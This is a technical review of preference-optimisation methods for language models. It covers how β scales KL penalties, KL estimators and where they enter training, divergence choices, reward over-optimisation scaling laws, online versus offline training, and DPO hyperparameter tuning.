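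The KL of this policy is 0.18 × log(0.18/0.5) + 0.29 × log(0.29/0.3) + 0.53 × log(0.53/0.2), or about 0.32. Its expected reward is 1.35, up from 0.70, and subtracting the penalty leaves 1.03. A policy that always gave the third answer would have an expected reward of 2, but its KL would be log(1/0.2), or 1.61, leaving only 0.39 after the penalty.

Now double every reward, or halve β instead:

| Rewards | β | Optimal policy | KL |
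| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 0.18, 0.29, 0.53 | 0.32 |
| 0, 2, 4 | 1 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 0, 1, 2 | 0.5 | 0.04, 0.16, 0.80 | 0.92 |

The last two rows are identical because the optimal policy depends only on the reward divided by β, so a value of β can't be interpreted without the scale of the rewards.

GRPO is an exception to the doubling rule when the KL penalty is a separate term in the loss. It usually divides each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation, so doubling the rewards changes nothing. The balance between reward and penalty depends instead on how much the scores vary within each group.

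### Converting β between DPO and SimPO

β values also can't be compared directly across losses without a separate reward model, because β multiplies a sum over tokens in DPO and a per-token average in SimPO. For a 200-token answer, SimPO's usual β of about 2 gives each token's log-probability a weight of 2/200 = 0.01, a tenth of its weight in DPO with β = 0.1. SimPO would need a β of 20 to match that DPO weight.

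The conversion helps explain why the best β values for DPO and SimPO look so different. When Pan and colleagues tuned both methods on four starting models, the best β was between 0.005 and 0.05 for DPO and always 2.5 for SimPO. Dividing 2.5 by a response length of 200 tokens gives 0.0125, which is within DPO's range. They tried only 2.0 and 2.5 for SimPO, so the true optimum may be higher. Meng and colleagues found that a β as large as 10, or 0.05 after the same conversion, worked better in some settings.

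No single conversion factor works for a whole dataset, because answers differ in length. With β = 2, a 100-token preferred answer has a weight of 0.02 per token and a 400-token rejected answer has 0.005. SimPO also has no reference model, so the conversion covers only the scale of the preference signal.

Other losses use β differently. IPO trains the gap between the winner's and the loser's log-probability ratios towards a target of 1/(2β), so a β of 0.001 sets a target of 500. Across the chat and summarisation set-ups that Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned, the best β ranged from 0.00003 for Cal-DPO to 2 for SimPO.

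### Estimating KL during training

Summing over every possible text is infeasible, so reinforcement learning code estimates the KL from sampled answers. The simplest estimate, K1, is log(π/π₀) for the sampled answer. A popular alternative, K3, is r − 1 − log r, where r is π₀/π. In practice, the code computes either estimate for each token and adds up the results.

For the optimal policy in the first row of the toy example, K1 is −1.03, −0.03 or 0.97, depending on the answer, and K3 is 0.77, 0.00 or 0.35. Weighted by how often the policy gives each answer, both average 0.32, the true KL. Many developers prefer K3 because it is never negative and varies less.

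Developers also choose where to put the KL estimate. PPO-based RLHF subtracts it from the reward, while GRPO usually adds it to the loss. The two placements can push the policy in different directions because changing the policy affects the KL in two ways. It changes which answers are sampled, and it changes log(π/π₀) for each answer. An estimate in the reward acts as a fixed penalty on the sampled answer, so training makes heavily penalised answers less probable, which accounts for the first effect. When the estimate is in the loss, training differentiates the estimate while holding the sampled answers fixed, which accounts for only the second effect.

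For K1, the second effect averages to zero. Probabilities add up to one, so when some answers become more probable, others become less so, and the changes in log-probability cancel when weighted by how often the policy gives each answer. K1 therefore restrains the policy correctly when used in the reward but adds only noise when used in the loss.

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, worked out the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, for all four combinations. They then trained two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on competition maths problems with each one:

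| Estimate | Place | Correct gradient on average? | Training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K1 | Reward | Yes | Stable |
| K1 | Loss | No | Often unstable |
| K3 | Reward | No | Collapsed |
| K3 | Loss | No | Stable |

K3 in the loss, the usual choice for GRPO, follows the gradient of the forward KL for each token. Researchers who use it may describe their penalty as reverse KL while training with something closer to forward KL. K3 in the reward is worse because, for a one-token answer, its gradient is that of the reverse KL minus the forward KL, so making some of the reference model's answers extremely improbable improves the training objective. This may help explain the collapse.

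Of the two stable combinations, K1 in the reward scored higher than K3 in the loss on every test. With β = 0.05, the average gains were 6% on maths and 19% on college science questions for the Qwen model, and 16% and 4% for the Llama model. But the same β may not constrain the policy equally in both set-ups, because the two penalties have different gradients. Lower values of β gave higher scores in both, so part of the gap could come from K3 in the loss constraining the policy more. A comparison at equal measured KL would separate this effect from any advantage of K1 in the reward itself.

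Whether the penalty works better in the reward or in the loss also depends on the divergence. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2-large with PPO to write positive film reviews. With forward KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence, a penalty in the reward varied too widely for PPO's reward predictor to learn properly, and putting the penalty in the loss worked better.

### Evidence on the choice of divergence

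Wang and colleagues also extended DPO to other divergences by replacing the logarithm in its loss. If u is π/π₀, DPO's score β log u becomes −β/u for forward KL and β log(2u/(1 + u)) for Jensen–Shannon divergence. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on a public set of human preferences. The table also includes an α-divergence, one of a family that lies between reverse and forward KL:

| Divergence | Accuracy | Share of word pairs that are distinct |
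| --- | --- | --- |
| Reverse KL | 67.2% | 15.1% |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.8% | 15.9% |
| α-divergence (α = 0.5) | 61.7% | 20.6% |
| Forward KL | 54.3% | 21.0% |

The definitions predict the trade-off between accuracy and variety. Accuracy appears to be the share of test pairs that the policy ranked correctly, and all the percentages are consistent with a test set of 256 pairs. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon divergence by a single pair. Forward KL's deficit is too large to dismiss as noise, but it may partly reflect β. Forward KL's score, −β/u, starts at −β and cannot exceed zero. With β = 0.1, the value in the film-review experiments, raising the winner's probability alone could lower the loss only from 0.69 to 0.64, so most of the learning would have to come from making the loser less probable.

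Huang and colleagues argue that reverse KL is too weak when the reward model makes mistakes. Suppose the reward model wrongly gives one nonsensical answer a reward of 2 and gives every other answer 0. The reference model produces the nonsensical answer once in a billion times. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under reverse KL multiplies the odds of that answer by exp(20), about 485 million, and produces it about a third of the time. Under Huang and colleagues' penalty, which adds chi-squared divergence to reverse KL, the answer is only about 18 times as probable as under the reference model.

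Huang and colleagues' method, χPO, replaces DPO's log u with u + log u. The logarithm is still needed because, with chi-squared divergence alone, an answer's probability can fall to exactly zero, and the derivation of a DPO-style loss then fails. They prove that χPO can perform about as well as any policy whose answers the preference data cover well, whereas DPO's guarantee depends on how well the data cover every policy it might produce. The proof assumes Bradley–Terry preferences, pairs sampled from the reference model, and a suitable β, whose best value depends on quantities that nobody knows in advance.

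Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, compared six divergences as ways to separate preferred from rejected answers, not as penalties for leaving the reference model. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model five times with each divergence and measured how well it recovered a reward model's ranking of five answers. "Reverse KL" came first, with a rank correlation of 0.165, and "KL" came last, with 0.093, but these results don't show whether reverse KL is the better penalty. The formula that Haldar and colleagues label "reverse KL" is also the one Wang and colleagues call forward KL, so a table should give the formula as well as the name.

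### When more reward makes answers worse

The main reason for a penalty is over-optimisation, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines as the stage at which a higher reward-model score comes with lower true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it in an artificial setting where they knew the true quality. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges to label 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models on these labels and optimised policies against the smaller models. As a policy moved away from its starting checkpoint, its true score first rose and then fell, even though the smaller reward model's score kept rising.

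If d is the square root of the KL from the starting checkpoint, the true score under PPO closely followed

d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the results. The peak is at d = exp(a/b − 1). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.5, the score rises to 1.36 at a KL of 7.4 and is back at zero, its starting value, at a KL of about 55. For picking the best of n samples, the curve was d × (a − bd). The team fitted that curve on up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more labels led to higher peaks.

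Methods without a separate reward model have the same problem. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality and found that the PPO formula also fitted these methods. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the evidence that quality rises and then falls is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula. Correcting for answer length changed the curve but did not stop the decline.

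Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty. A policy's true score depended on the KL it had reached, whatever the penalty had been, so the penalty worked like stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to hyperparameters. In their other PPO runs they set the penalty to zero (β = 0), but PPO still restrained the policy somewhat by limiting how far it moved in each update.

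### Comparing curves instead of points

Suppose two methods follow exactly the same invented curve, with a = 1 and b = 0.5. One run stops at a KL of 1 and scores 1.00, and the other stops at 7.4 and scores 1.36. A table with one row per method would show a clear winner, although the runs differ only in the KL at which they stopped. If the second run had continued to a KL of 50, it would have scored 0.16 and the ranking would have reversed.

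Plotting quality against measured KL lets researchers compare methods without converting between their β values, because β only determines where a run falls on its method's curve. They train each method at several values of β, sample answers from each resulting policy and average log(π/π₀) over those answers to estimate the KL. π₀ should be the shared starting checkpoint for every method, including those whose loss has no reference model or a different one. One method is better than another over a range of KL if its curve is higher there.

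Gorbatovski and colleagues drew such curves for their eight losses on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using the best learning rate for each β. The pairwise losses also lead in these curves, but the confidence intervals overlap. The curves for ORPO and ASFT do not begin near zero even at high β, since these losses don't pull the policy towards a reference model.

### What KL misses

KL measures how much the probabilities have changed, not whether the change is harmful. Two hypothetical policies illustrate this. The first starts every answer with "Sure!", which the reference model did 5% of the time, and is otherwise unchanged. Its KL is log 20, or 3.0. The second gives dangerous instructions in 1% of its answers, where the reference model did so once in a million, but its KL is only 0.08. On a plot of quality against KL, the first policy would appear to have drifted much further, even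 though its change is harmless.

Chi-squared divergence ranks these two the other way round, at 19 for the habit and 100 for the dangerous answers, because it is very sensitive to rare answers becoming more common. It still measures probability, not harm. If the reference model gave dangerous instructions in 0.5% of its answers, a rise to 1% would leave both measures close to zero.

Gao and colleagues raise the same objection. In their experiments, PPO reached a given true score, and began to over-optimise, at a much higher KL than best-of-n sampling. They conclude that researchers shouldn't use KL to compare how much different kinds of algorithm have optimised. Some changes to a policy add KL without affecting the reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour greatly. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the true score against the reward model's score, but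 that comparison works only if the methods share a reward model.

The objection weakens comparisons between very different procedures, such as PPO and best-of-n sampling. It matters less for comparisons between losses used to train the same checkpoint on the same pairs, where the runs are more likely to diverge from the reference model in similar ways. In either case, safety needs separate tests, because a low KL is not evidence of it.

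### What to record about the penalty

A table should state which divergence the run penalised, where the penalty entered, the value of β and what β multiplied. Runs with a reward in the objective also need its scale. The entries for five runs look like this:

| Run | Divergence penalty | Where it enters | β | What β multiplies | Reward scale |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shah and colleagues, K1 | Reverse KL | Reward | 0.05 | Sum over tokens | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
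| Shah and colleagues, K3 | Reverse KL in name, forward KL per token in effect | Loss | 0.05 | Sum over tokens | 1 if correct, otherwise 0 |
| Gao and colleagues, main PPO runs | None, but PPO limits each update | – | 0 | – | Reward model's raw scores |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, DPO on Llama 3.1 8B | Reverse KL, through DPO's derivation | Loss | 0.003 | Log-probability ratio, summed over tokens | – |
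| Gorbatovski and colleagues, SimPO on Llama 3.1 8B | None | – | 1.0 | Log-probability, averaged over tokens | – |

With Tülu 3's 10 points for a correct answer, the β of 0.05 in the first two rows would correspond to 0.5.

Each run also needs its measured KL from the starting checkpoint and its average answer length, because KL adds up over tokens and longer answers tend to have more of it. The prompts and sampling settings belong next to the KL figure. For example, Gorbatovski and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.9 and only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Answers sampled this way don't follow the policy's exact probabilities, so another team using different settings could get a different KL for the same model.

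## Online, offline, on-policy and iterative training

"Online" can mean that the policy writes new answers during training, that someone judges new answers during training, or that the answers come from a recent version of the policy. These usually go together but don't have to, so a single online-or-offline column can hide a confound.

In offline training, the answers and labels are fixed before training starts. In online training, the policy generates new answers as it trains, and a labeller, usually a reward model, judges them. Iterative training does this in rounds. In each round, the latest policy answers a set of prompts, a labeller judges the answers, and the policy then trains on the whole set. An answer is on-policy if the current policy generated it and off-policy if an earlier version or another model did.

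The age of an answer is the number of policy updates since the version that generated it. If the generating model receives the latest weights every s updates, its answers are between 0 and s − 1 updates old. The average age is 4.5 updates when s = 10, and about 250 in iterative training with rounds of 500 updates.

### Methods on three scales

A method can sample new answers without having them judged. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, designed HyPO, which runs DPO on fixed pairs and samples new answers only to estimate the KL penalty. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, likewise call a method online although it collects no new judgements.

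| Method | New answers during training? | New judgements? | Age of the answers, in updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard DPO | No | No | Undefined if other models wrote them |
| DPO on pairs sampled once from the starting checkpoint | No | No | 0 at the first update, then rising throughout |
| Iterative DPO | Yes, every round | Yes | From 0 to the length of a round |
| Online DPO | Yes, every update | Yes | 0 |
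| PPO, four updates per batch | Yes, every four updates | Yes | 0 to 3 |
| GRPO, one update per batch | Yes, every update | Yes | 0 |
| HyPO | Yes, every update | No | 0 for the new answers |

DPO on pairs from the starting checkpoint is particularly hard to classify. In *OffSeeker* (2026), a research agent attempted each task several times after SFT, and its best and worst attempts became about 21,000 pairs for DPO. The run is offline, but its first update is on-policy because the model being trained is the one that generated the pairs. After 300 updates, the model has changed but is still training on answers from the starting checkpoint.

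The "yes" for new judgements can also mislead, because a reward model trained only on the original pairs adds no information about preferences. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) therefore classes PPO with a learned reward model as a form of offline reinforcement learning, even though PPO keeps sampling new answers.

Papers also define "on-policy" differently. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) gives four updates per batch as a typical value for GRPO and calls this near on-policy. *Li²SAO* (2026) considers asynchronous training, where the policy keeps updating while other answers are still being generated, and counts a token as off-policy only if the policy version that generated it is more than one version behind the current one. Even tokens sampled from the current version may not be exactly on-policy, because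 the programs for sampling and training can differ in implementation or numerical precision and so give different probabilities from the same weights (Zhang and Zhang, 2026, *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*).

The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) places online preference optimisation between offline preference training and on-policy reinforcement learning. This fits iterative DPO, but online DPO that generates new answers at every update uses fresher data than PPO with four updates per batch, so the methods can't all be ordered on a single scale.

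### One name for different methods

Rafailov and colleagues trained DPO on fixed pairs, and most tables use "DPO" to mean this. However, the DPO loss needs only two answers and a label, which can come from any source. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the same loss, but their policy generates new candidate answers at each step and a model labels them. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse an "on-policy DPO" that collects data in batches, and note that such methods are, strictly speaking, only partly online.

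Baselines can change in the same way. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) proposes a method that learns from fixed preferences and then from online rewards. The paper also gives DPO an online stage, on the grounds that a comparison with purely offline DPO would be unfair. That is reasonable, but it means the paper's "DPO" row can't be compared with the DPO row of an offline study. GRPO is normally an online method, but Zhang and Zhang ran it offline in one experiment, using a fixed pool of answers.

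### The same loss with different answers

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares online and offline training using the IPO loss and the same SFT model for both. An 11-billion-parameter preference model stood in for human judges and relabelled four public datasets. The offline runs trained directly on these pairs. For the online runs, a 770-million-parameter preference model was trained on the same pairs and then labelled new answers from the policy. Online training therefore used no extra judgements from the 11-billion-parameter model.

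At the same KL from the SFT model, the online policies generally had higher win rates than the offline ones, and their best results were higher on all four datasets. The gap was larger for summarisation and helpfulness than for chat and harmlessness. Tuning probably doesn't explain the online advantage, because the team tried several learning rates and penalty strengths offline and trained for up to 20,000 updates, while the online runs used one setting and 4,000 updates. However, that setting had already been tuned extensively on the summarisation task.

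To find the cause, the team saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000 at 32 per update. Training on them in their original order reproduces the online run. Shuffling them keeps every answer and label, but the answers no longer come from the policy as it is at that point in training. The shuffled pairs gave little improvement over the ordinary offline data, except on the chat dataset, where they came close to online training. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. With this loss, then, the results depended on when the policy saw each answer as well as which answers it saw.

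The effect of timing depended on the loss and the model size. When the team replaced IPO with SFT on the winner of each pair, shuffled data did about as well as online training. Larger policies (up to 11 billion parameters) gained more from the shuffled pairs on two of three tasks, while the gap between online training and ordinary offline data shrank more slowly. The results for small policies may therefore overstate how much timing matters for large ones.

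Offline training on pairs written by a fully trained online policy produced a model only slightly better than the SFT model. The answers in those pairs were better than the SFT model's own, but too different from them to help much. Pairs in which at least one answer came from the SFT model worked better. This supports sampling DPO pairs from the starting checkpoint when online training is too expensive.

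### How much age matters

A developer can train on old answers either by collecting a large batch and going through it once or by reusing a small batch several times. Tajwar and colleagues varied the two separately.

One experiment ran PPO with 64 answers per update and collected them in batches of 64 to 256, so the oldest answers were at most three updates old. Smaller batches worked better when the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, but batch size hardly mattered when the reward favoured answers of average length, which the model already wrote. Fresh answers therefore help most when the starting model rarely writes good ones, and a test on which that model already does well may show no benefit.

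With PPO, reusing each batch eight times did about as well as using it once. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to PPO's clipping, but clipping was also active when larger batches hurt performance, so it can't be the whole explanation.

Later results with GRPO also show that clipping matters. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a 1-billion-parameter model learned grade-school maths from batches of 256 answers, with 32 updates per batch. An on-policy run reached 52.6%. Two methods that clip the probability ratio between the current and the sampling policy scored between 52.1% and 53.8% over two seeds each. Runs that ignored the answers' age, or used the ratio without clipping, scored between 46.3% and 49.1%. With two seeds per clipped method, the results can't rule out a small loss in accuracy from older answers, but they make a large one unlikely at this setting.

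Clipping may not be enough when samples are many updates old. Zhang and Zhang found that GRPO's accuracy declined as the number of updates per round of data collection rose from 8 to 128, while their own method's accuracy held steady. An additional correction improved GRPO at 128 updates but still left it less accurate than their method.

The number of updates is an imperfect measure of the answers' age, because one update at a high learning rate changes the policy more than ten at a low rate. The KL divergence between the current policy and the version that generated the answers is more comparable across runs. Tajwar and colleagues tracked it in their simplest experiments.

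### From offline to online in steps

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied s, the number of updates between refreshes of the sampling model. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct separately on maths problems, where a program checked the answers, and on chat prompts, where a reward model scored the responses. The evaluations included Math500, a set of 500 competition problems, and two chat tests judged by GPT-4o.

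| Training | s | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 47.4% | 32.0% | 27.8% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 39.4% | 38.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9% | – | – |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 61.1% | 43.0% |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | – | 58.5% | 49.8% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1% | 59.1% | 54.3% |

Refreshing at all was better than not refreshing, but doing it more often added little. The main exception is Arena-Hard, where s = 10 trailed s = 1 by seven points. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, the scores were 59.4% and 60.1%, so that gap may come from the judge. On the chat prompts, however, s = 100 was too unstable to use, so there are limits to how old the answers can be.

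The maths comparison is confounded because the semi-online and online runs updated the reference model along with the sampling model, while the offline run kept it fixed. Lanchantin and colleagues updated the reference because online DPO with a fixed one collapsed into very short answers. The choice of reference can matter a great deal in online training. Zhang and Zhang's method averaged 46.58 on five maths tests with a regularly updated reference and 32.96 with a fixed one. The five-point advantage over offline DPO on Math500 may therefore come partly from updating the reference model.

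On the chat prompts, all DPO runs had the same fixed reference, β and learning rate, so the gap of about 20 points on AlpacaEval is better evidence for refreshing. However, the offline run may have used less data. The runs used 1,000 prompts and up to 1,500 updates of 32 prompts, or 48 passes. Lanchantin and colleagues do not specify whether the offline run kept one pair per prompt or sampled new answers from the unrefreshed model on every pass. If it kept one pair per prompt, it had 1,000 labelled pairs while the online run had up to 48,000. Otherwise, the numbers were equal. The comparisons between different values of s avoid this problem, since all those runs kept sampling new answers.

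The results don't show whether online DPO or GRPO is better. GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard with GPT-4o as the judge, but with the older judge it scored 55.0% to online DPO's 60.1%. The two methods also used different values of β, and GRPO learned from the whole group of answers while DPO learned from only one pair.

### The coverage argument

Song and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for the advantage of online methods, based on coverage, which is how well the training answers represent the answers a policy may give. Assuming that the reference model wrote the training answers, they measure coverage by the largest value of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x), the ratio of an answer's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference model. A low value means good coverage. If an answer's probability rises from 0.1% to 20%, its ratio is 200, so an error on that answer counts 200 times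 as much for the new policy as it did in the training data.

Let ε be the average squared error of the learned or implicit reward on answers from the reference model. Song and colleagues prove that, up to a constant, the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most

C_global × √ε for DPO

C_local × √ε for RLHF

where C_global is the largest ratio over all possible policies, and C_local is the largest ratio over policies within a certain KL of the reference model. C_local can never be larger than C_global and is often much smaller. The KL penalty keeps an RLHF policy within that distance, provided that the reward model's scores are bounded. DPO has no such guarantee, because its loss is computed only on the fixed answers.

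An adaptation of their counterexample shows how a small error can grow. Suppose the reference model gives answers A and B half the time each, and a terrible answer C once in a billion times. A and B are equally good, so their true rewards are both 0. With β = 0.1, if a DPO policy's implicit rewards for A and B are both 0.01 too low, it gives each of them about 45% of the time and C the remaining 9.5%. The training pairs almost never contain C, and nothing in the loss corrects the mistake.

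An online method would sample C in about one answer in ten. The KL penalty for C would then be 0.1 × log(0.095/10⁻⁹), or about 1.8, and training would make C less probable unless the reward model scored it at least that far above A and B. This protection fails if the reward model badly overrates C, as in Huang and colleagues' example of the nonsensical answer. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with a modest KL can still have very large ratios, so their guarantee is useful only when C_local is reasonably small.

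HyPO tests whether new answers help without new judgements. On Reddit summarisation, averaged over three seeds, its win rate was 46.4%, against 42.2% for DPO, with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 50.5% against 44.4% with a 2.8-billion-parameter one. KL was also lower, at 27.1 against 44.9 for the smaller model and 49.0 against 69.0 for the larger. This fits the theory, but HyPO also adds a second penalty with its own coefficient. Comparing it with DPO at a β large enough to give a similar KL would show whether the new answers were necessary.

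Kim and colleagues analyse what happens when each round also brings new judgements. A slightly better policy produces more of the answers that matter, which makes the next round of labels more informative. Let C be their measure of initial coverage, R a bound on how far the best policy can be from the starting one, and ε now the permitted error in the policy's parameters. Ignoring constants and minor factors, they find that offline DPO needs at least C/ε² labels in the worst case, while on-policy DPO needs the larger of R²/ε² and C × log(R/ε). With C = 1,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, these formulas give 100,000 labels for offline DPO and about 3,900 for on-policy DPO.

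The proof assumes a simplified class of policies and a labeller that always reflects the true preferences. In practice, a fixed model usually labels the new answers. Tang and colleagues found that their preference model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the original data. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) warns that online training may do poorly unless developers keep updating the labelling model.

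Tang and colleagues' shuffling experiment is the main evidence against coverage as a full explanation. The shuffled pairs covered the same answers as the online run but usually did not produce the same gain. The difference may come from the order of individual updates, which neither theory models.

### Equal prompts, labels, updates or computing

To compare online and offline training fairly, researchers have to decide what to hold equal. As an invented example, suppose an offline run makes three passes over 10,000 existing pairs of answers, one pair per prompt, with 50 pairs per update. Training on a pair takes one unit of computing, and writing and scoring two new answers takes three.

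| Run | Prompts | Labelled pairs | Updates | Computing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline, three passes | 10,000 | 10,000 | 600 | 30,000 |
| Online, equal prompts and updates | 10,000 | 30,000 | 600 | 120,000 |
| Online, equal prompts and labels | 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 40,000 |
| Online, equal computing | 7,500 | 7,500 | 150 | 30,000 |

No online run matches the offline one in all four columns. If the offline run made only a single pass, an online run could match its prompts, labels and updates, but it would still use 40,000 units against 10,000, because someone else has already generated the offline answers.

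Which settings to match depends on the question. To learn whether fresh answers help, a researcher can sample the offline pairs from the starting checkpoint and make one pass over them, then run online training on the same prompts with the same labeller, number of pairs and number of updates. If the total includes the compute used to sample the offline pairs, the two runs also use nearly equal compute. The main remaining difference is then whether the answers come from the starting checkpoint or from the model as it trains.

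A developer who pays people to judge answers most needs a comparison in which each method uses the same number of human judgements. Labels from a reward model need a separate count because they are easy to produce once the model exists. Tang and colleagues' online runs used 128,000 new reward-model labels but no more original judgements than the offline runs. Someone choosing a complete recipe needs a comparison at equal compute or equal elapsed time. Runs that use the same compute can take different amounts of time, because the answers for an offline run, or for the s updates between refreshes, can all be generated in parallel.

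Oh and colleagues show that two online methods can use the same number of labels but differ greatly in running time. They kept the prompt pool, starting model, labelling budget and number of updates fixed, and changed only which pairs the judge labelled. One method chose pairs at random. The other, active selection, chose prompts on which the policy was uncertain and then pairs with a large gap in implicit reward. Active selection gave no consistent improvement in win rate, although each cycle took about 20 times as long. In the same time, random selection could have labelled far more pairs.

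The one exception was Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness. Random selection cut its average score on general ability tests by 9.6 or 12.4 points, depending on the judge, while active selection left it almost unchanged. The drops varied widely between seeds (standard deviations of 15.9 and 14.1), so a few collapsed runs probably account for them. The study tested only one form of active selection, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

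### Entries for the comparison table

In place of "online" or "offline", a table should state how often the policy wrote new answers, who judged them, how old they were when the policy trained on them, and whether the loss corrected for age:

| Run | New answers | Judge of new answers | Age in updates | Correction for age |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tang and colleagues, offline IPO | None | – | Not sampled from the policy | None |
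| Tang and colleagues, online IPO | Every update | Preference model trained on the offline pairs | 0 | None |
| Song and colleagues, HyPO | Every update | None; used only for the KL penalty | 0 for new answers | None |
| Lanchantin and colleagues, semi-online DPO on chat | Every update, from a model refreshed every 10 | Athene-RM-8B, a reward model | 0 to 9 | None |
| *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, clipped GRPO | Every 32 updates | Verifier | 0 to 31 | Clipped probability ratio |

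Each run also needs its number of prompts, original judgements, model-generated labels and updates, along with the machine-hours for sampling, scoring and training.

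## Tuning effort, random variation and model size

A comparison can give two methods equal settings or equal tuning effort, but rarely both. Using the same learning rate, β, batch size and other settings for both methods isolates a change in the loss, but those settings may happen to suit only one of them. Researchers can instead spend the same tuning budget, measured by the number of settings tried or the amount of computing, on finding good values for each method. This gives each method a fair chance to do well, but the tuned methods then differ in settings as well as in loss.

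Papers often describe unequal tuning as equal. In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) compared DPO with three alternatives for teaching an 11-billion-parameter model grade-school maths. DPO scored 58.9% on GSM8K, IPO 56.4%, ORPO 55.4% and KTO 54.6%. *PORT* reports "extensive hyperparameter tuning for each method separately", but Lahlou and colleagues tuned DPO's learning rate, optimiser, number of passes and β, while for IPO and KTO they tuned only β and kept DPO's learning rate. KTO's developers recommend a learning rate two to ten times higher than DPO's.

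For ORPO, they tried three learning rates, one equal to DPO's and the others 100 and 800 times smaller. The best ORPO run used the smallest rate and scored almost the same as the SFT model, so this run may have hardly changed the model. They also chose the settings using the same GSM8K test problems that produced the final scores, which favours whichever method has more settings to choose from.

Giving every method the same number of settings does not fully equalise tuning effort. In Tülu 3, PPO needed about 14 times as many machine-hours as DPO, so trying ten settings of each would give PPO about 14 times the computing. Methods also differ in how many hyperparameters they have. With 27 runs, a researcher who tries every combination can test 27 values of one hyperparameter, but only three values of each if there are three.

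### What tuning does to DPO

Mahadik and colleagues measured how much tuning matters within a single method, DPO. They trained Qwen3 models of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with 10 to 18 combinations of learning rate and β at each size. The main dataset, Dolci-Instruct-DPO, has about 259,000 training pairs. They scored every model on four chat tests graded by AI judges and seven tests with fixed answers, such as maths and science questions. Including extra runs on Llama models and a second dataset, the study took 11,849 H100 GPU-hours.

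At 4 billion parameters, the best and worst settings differ by 295 Elo points, more than the 176 points that the best DPO run gained over the SFT model. Each of the 16 settings in the grid was run only once, so some of the gap is luck. The highest and lowest of 16 random draws from a normal distribution lie about 3.5 standard deviations apart on average, so for luck alone to produce this gap, repeated runs at one setting would need a standard deviation of about 84 Elo points. One of two runs at the same setting would then typically beat the other 63% of the time. That seems like too much variation, so most of the gap is probably real, but small differences between neighbouring settings may not be.

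Developers often look for good settings by checking the validation loss, which here is the DPO loss on 1,300 pairs kept out of training. This takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write any answers. Mahadik and colleagues judged how well it works using normalised regret, which is 0 for the best setting in a group and 1 for the worst. If the best scores 60 and the worst 50, a setting that scores 57 has a regret of 0.3. Choosing the lowest validation loss led to an average regret of 0.50 on the fixed-answer tests and 0.62 on the chat tests. If scores were spread evenly, choosing at random would give an average of 0.5. For the smallest model, the setting with the lowest loss did worst on the chat tests.

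One reason is that β appears in the loss. If a policy's log-probability ratios for the two answers in a pair differ by 10, the same policy has a loss of 0.64 with β = 0.01 and 0.51 with β = 0.04. But comparing only settings with the same β did not fix the problem. The rank correlation between low loss and good overall scores then ranged from −0.67 for the smallest model to 0.67 for the largest. The share of training pairs that the policy ranks correctly doesn't depend on β in this way. It tracked overall scores very closely for the two smallest models (correlations of 0.95 and 1.00), but the correlation was negative at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

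Validation loss may still be useful for some purposes. In an earlier search, which used a differently trained SFT model and a wider range of settings, the lowest-loss setting had an average regret of 0.16 on the fixed-answer tests and 0.39 on the chat tests. A low loss on fixed pairs shows that the policy can distinguish between two existing answers, but it is only weak evidence of the quality of the new answers the policy writes.

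### Settings that do not transfer

The best learning rate depended on both the size of the model and the kind of test. These are the best rates found for the main dataset, in millionths:

| Model size | All tests | Chat tests | Fixed-answer tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 1.7 billion | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 billion | 2 | 0.4 | 2 |
| 8 billion | 1 | 0.4 | 4 |
| 14 billion | 0.4 | 0.4 | 4 |

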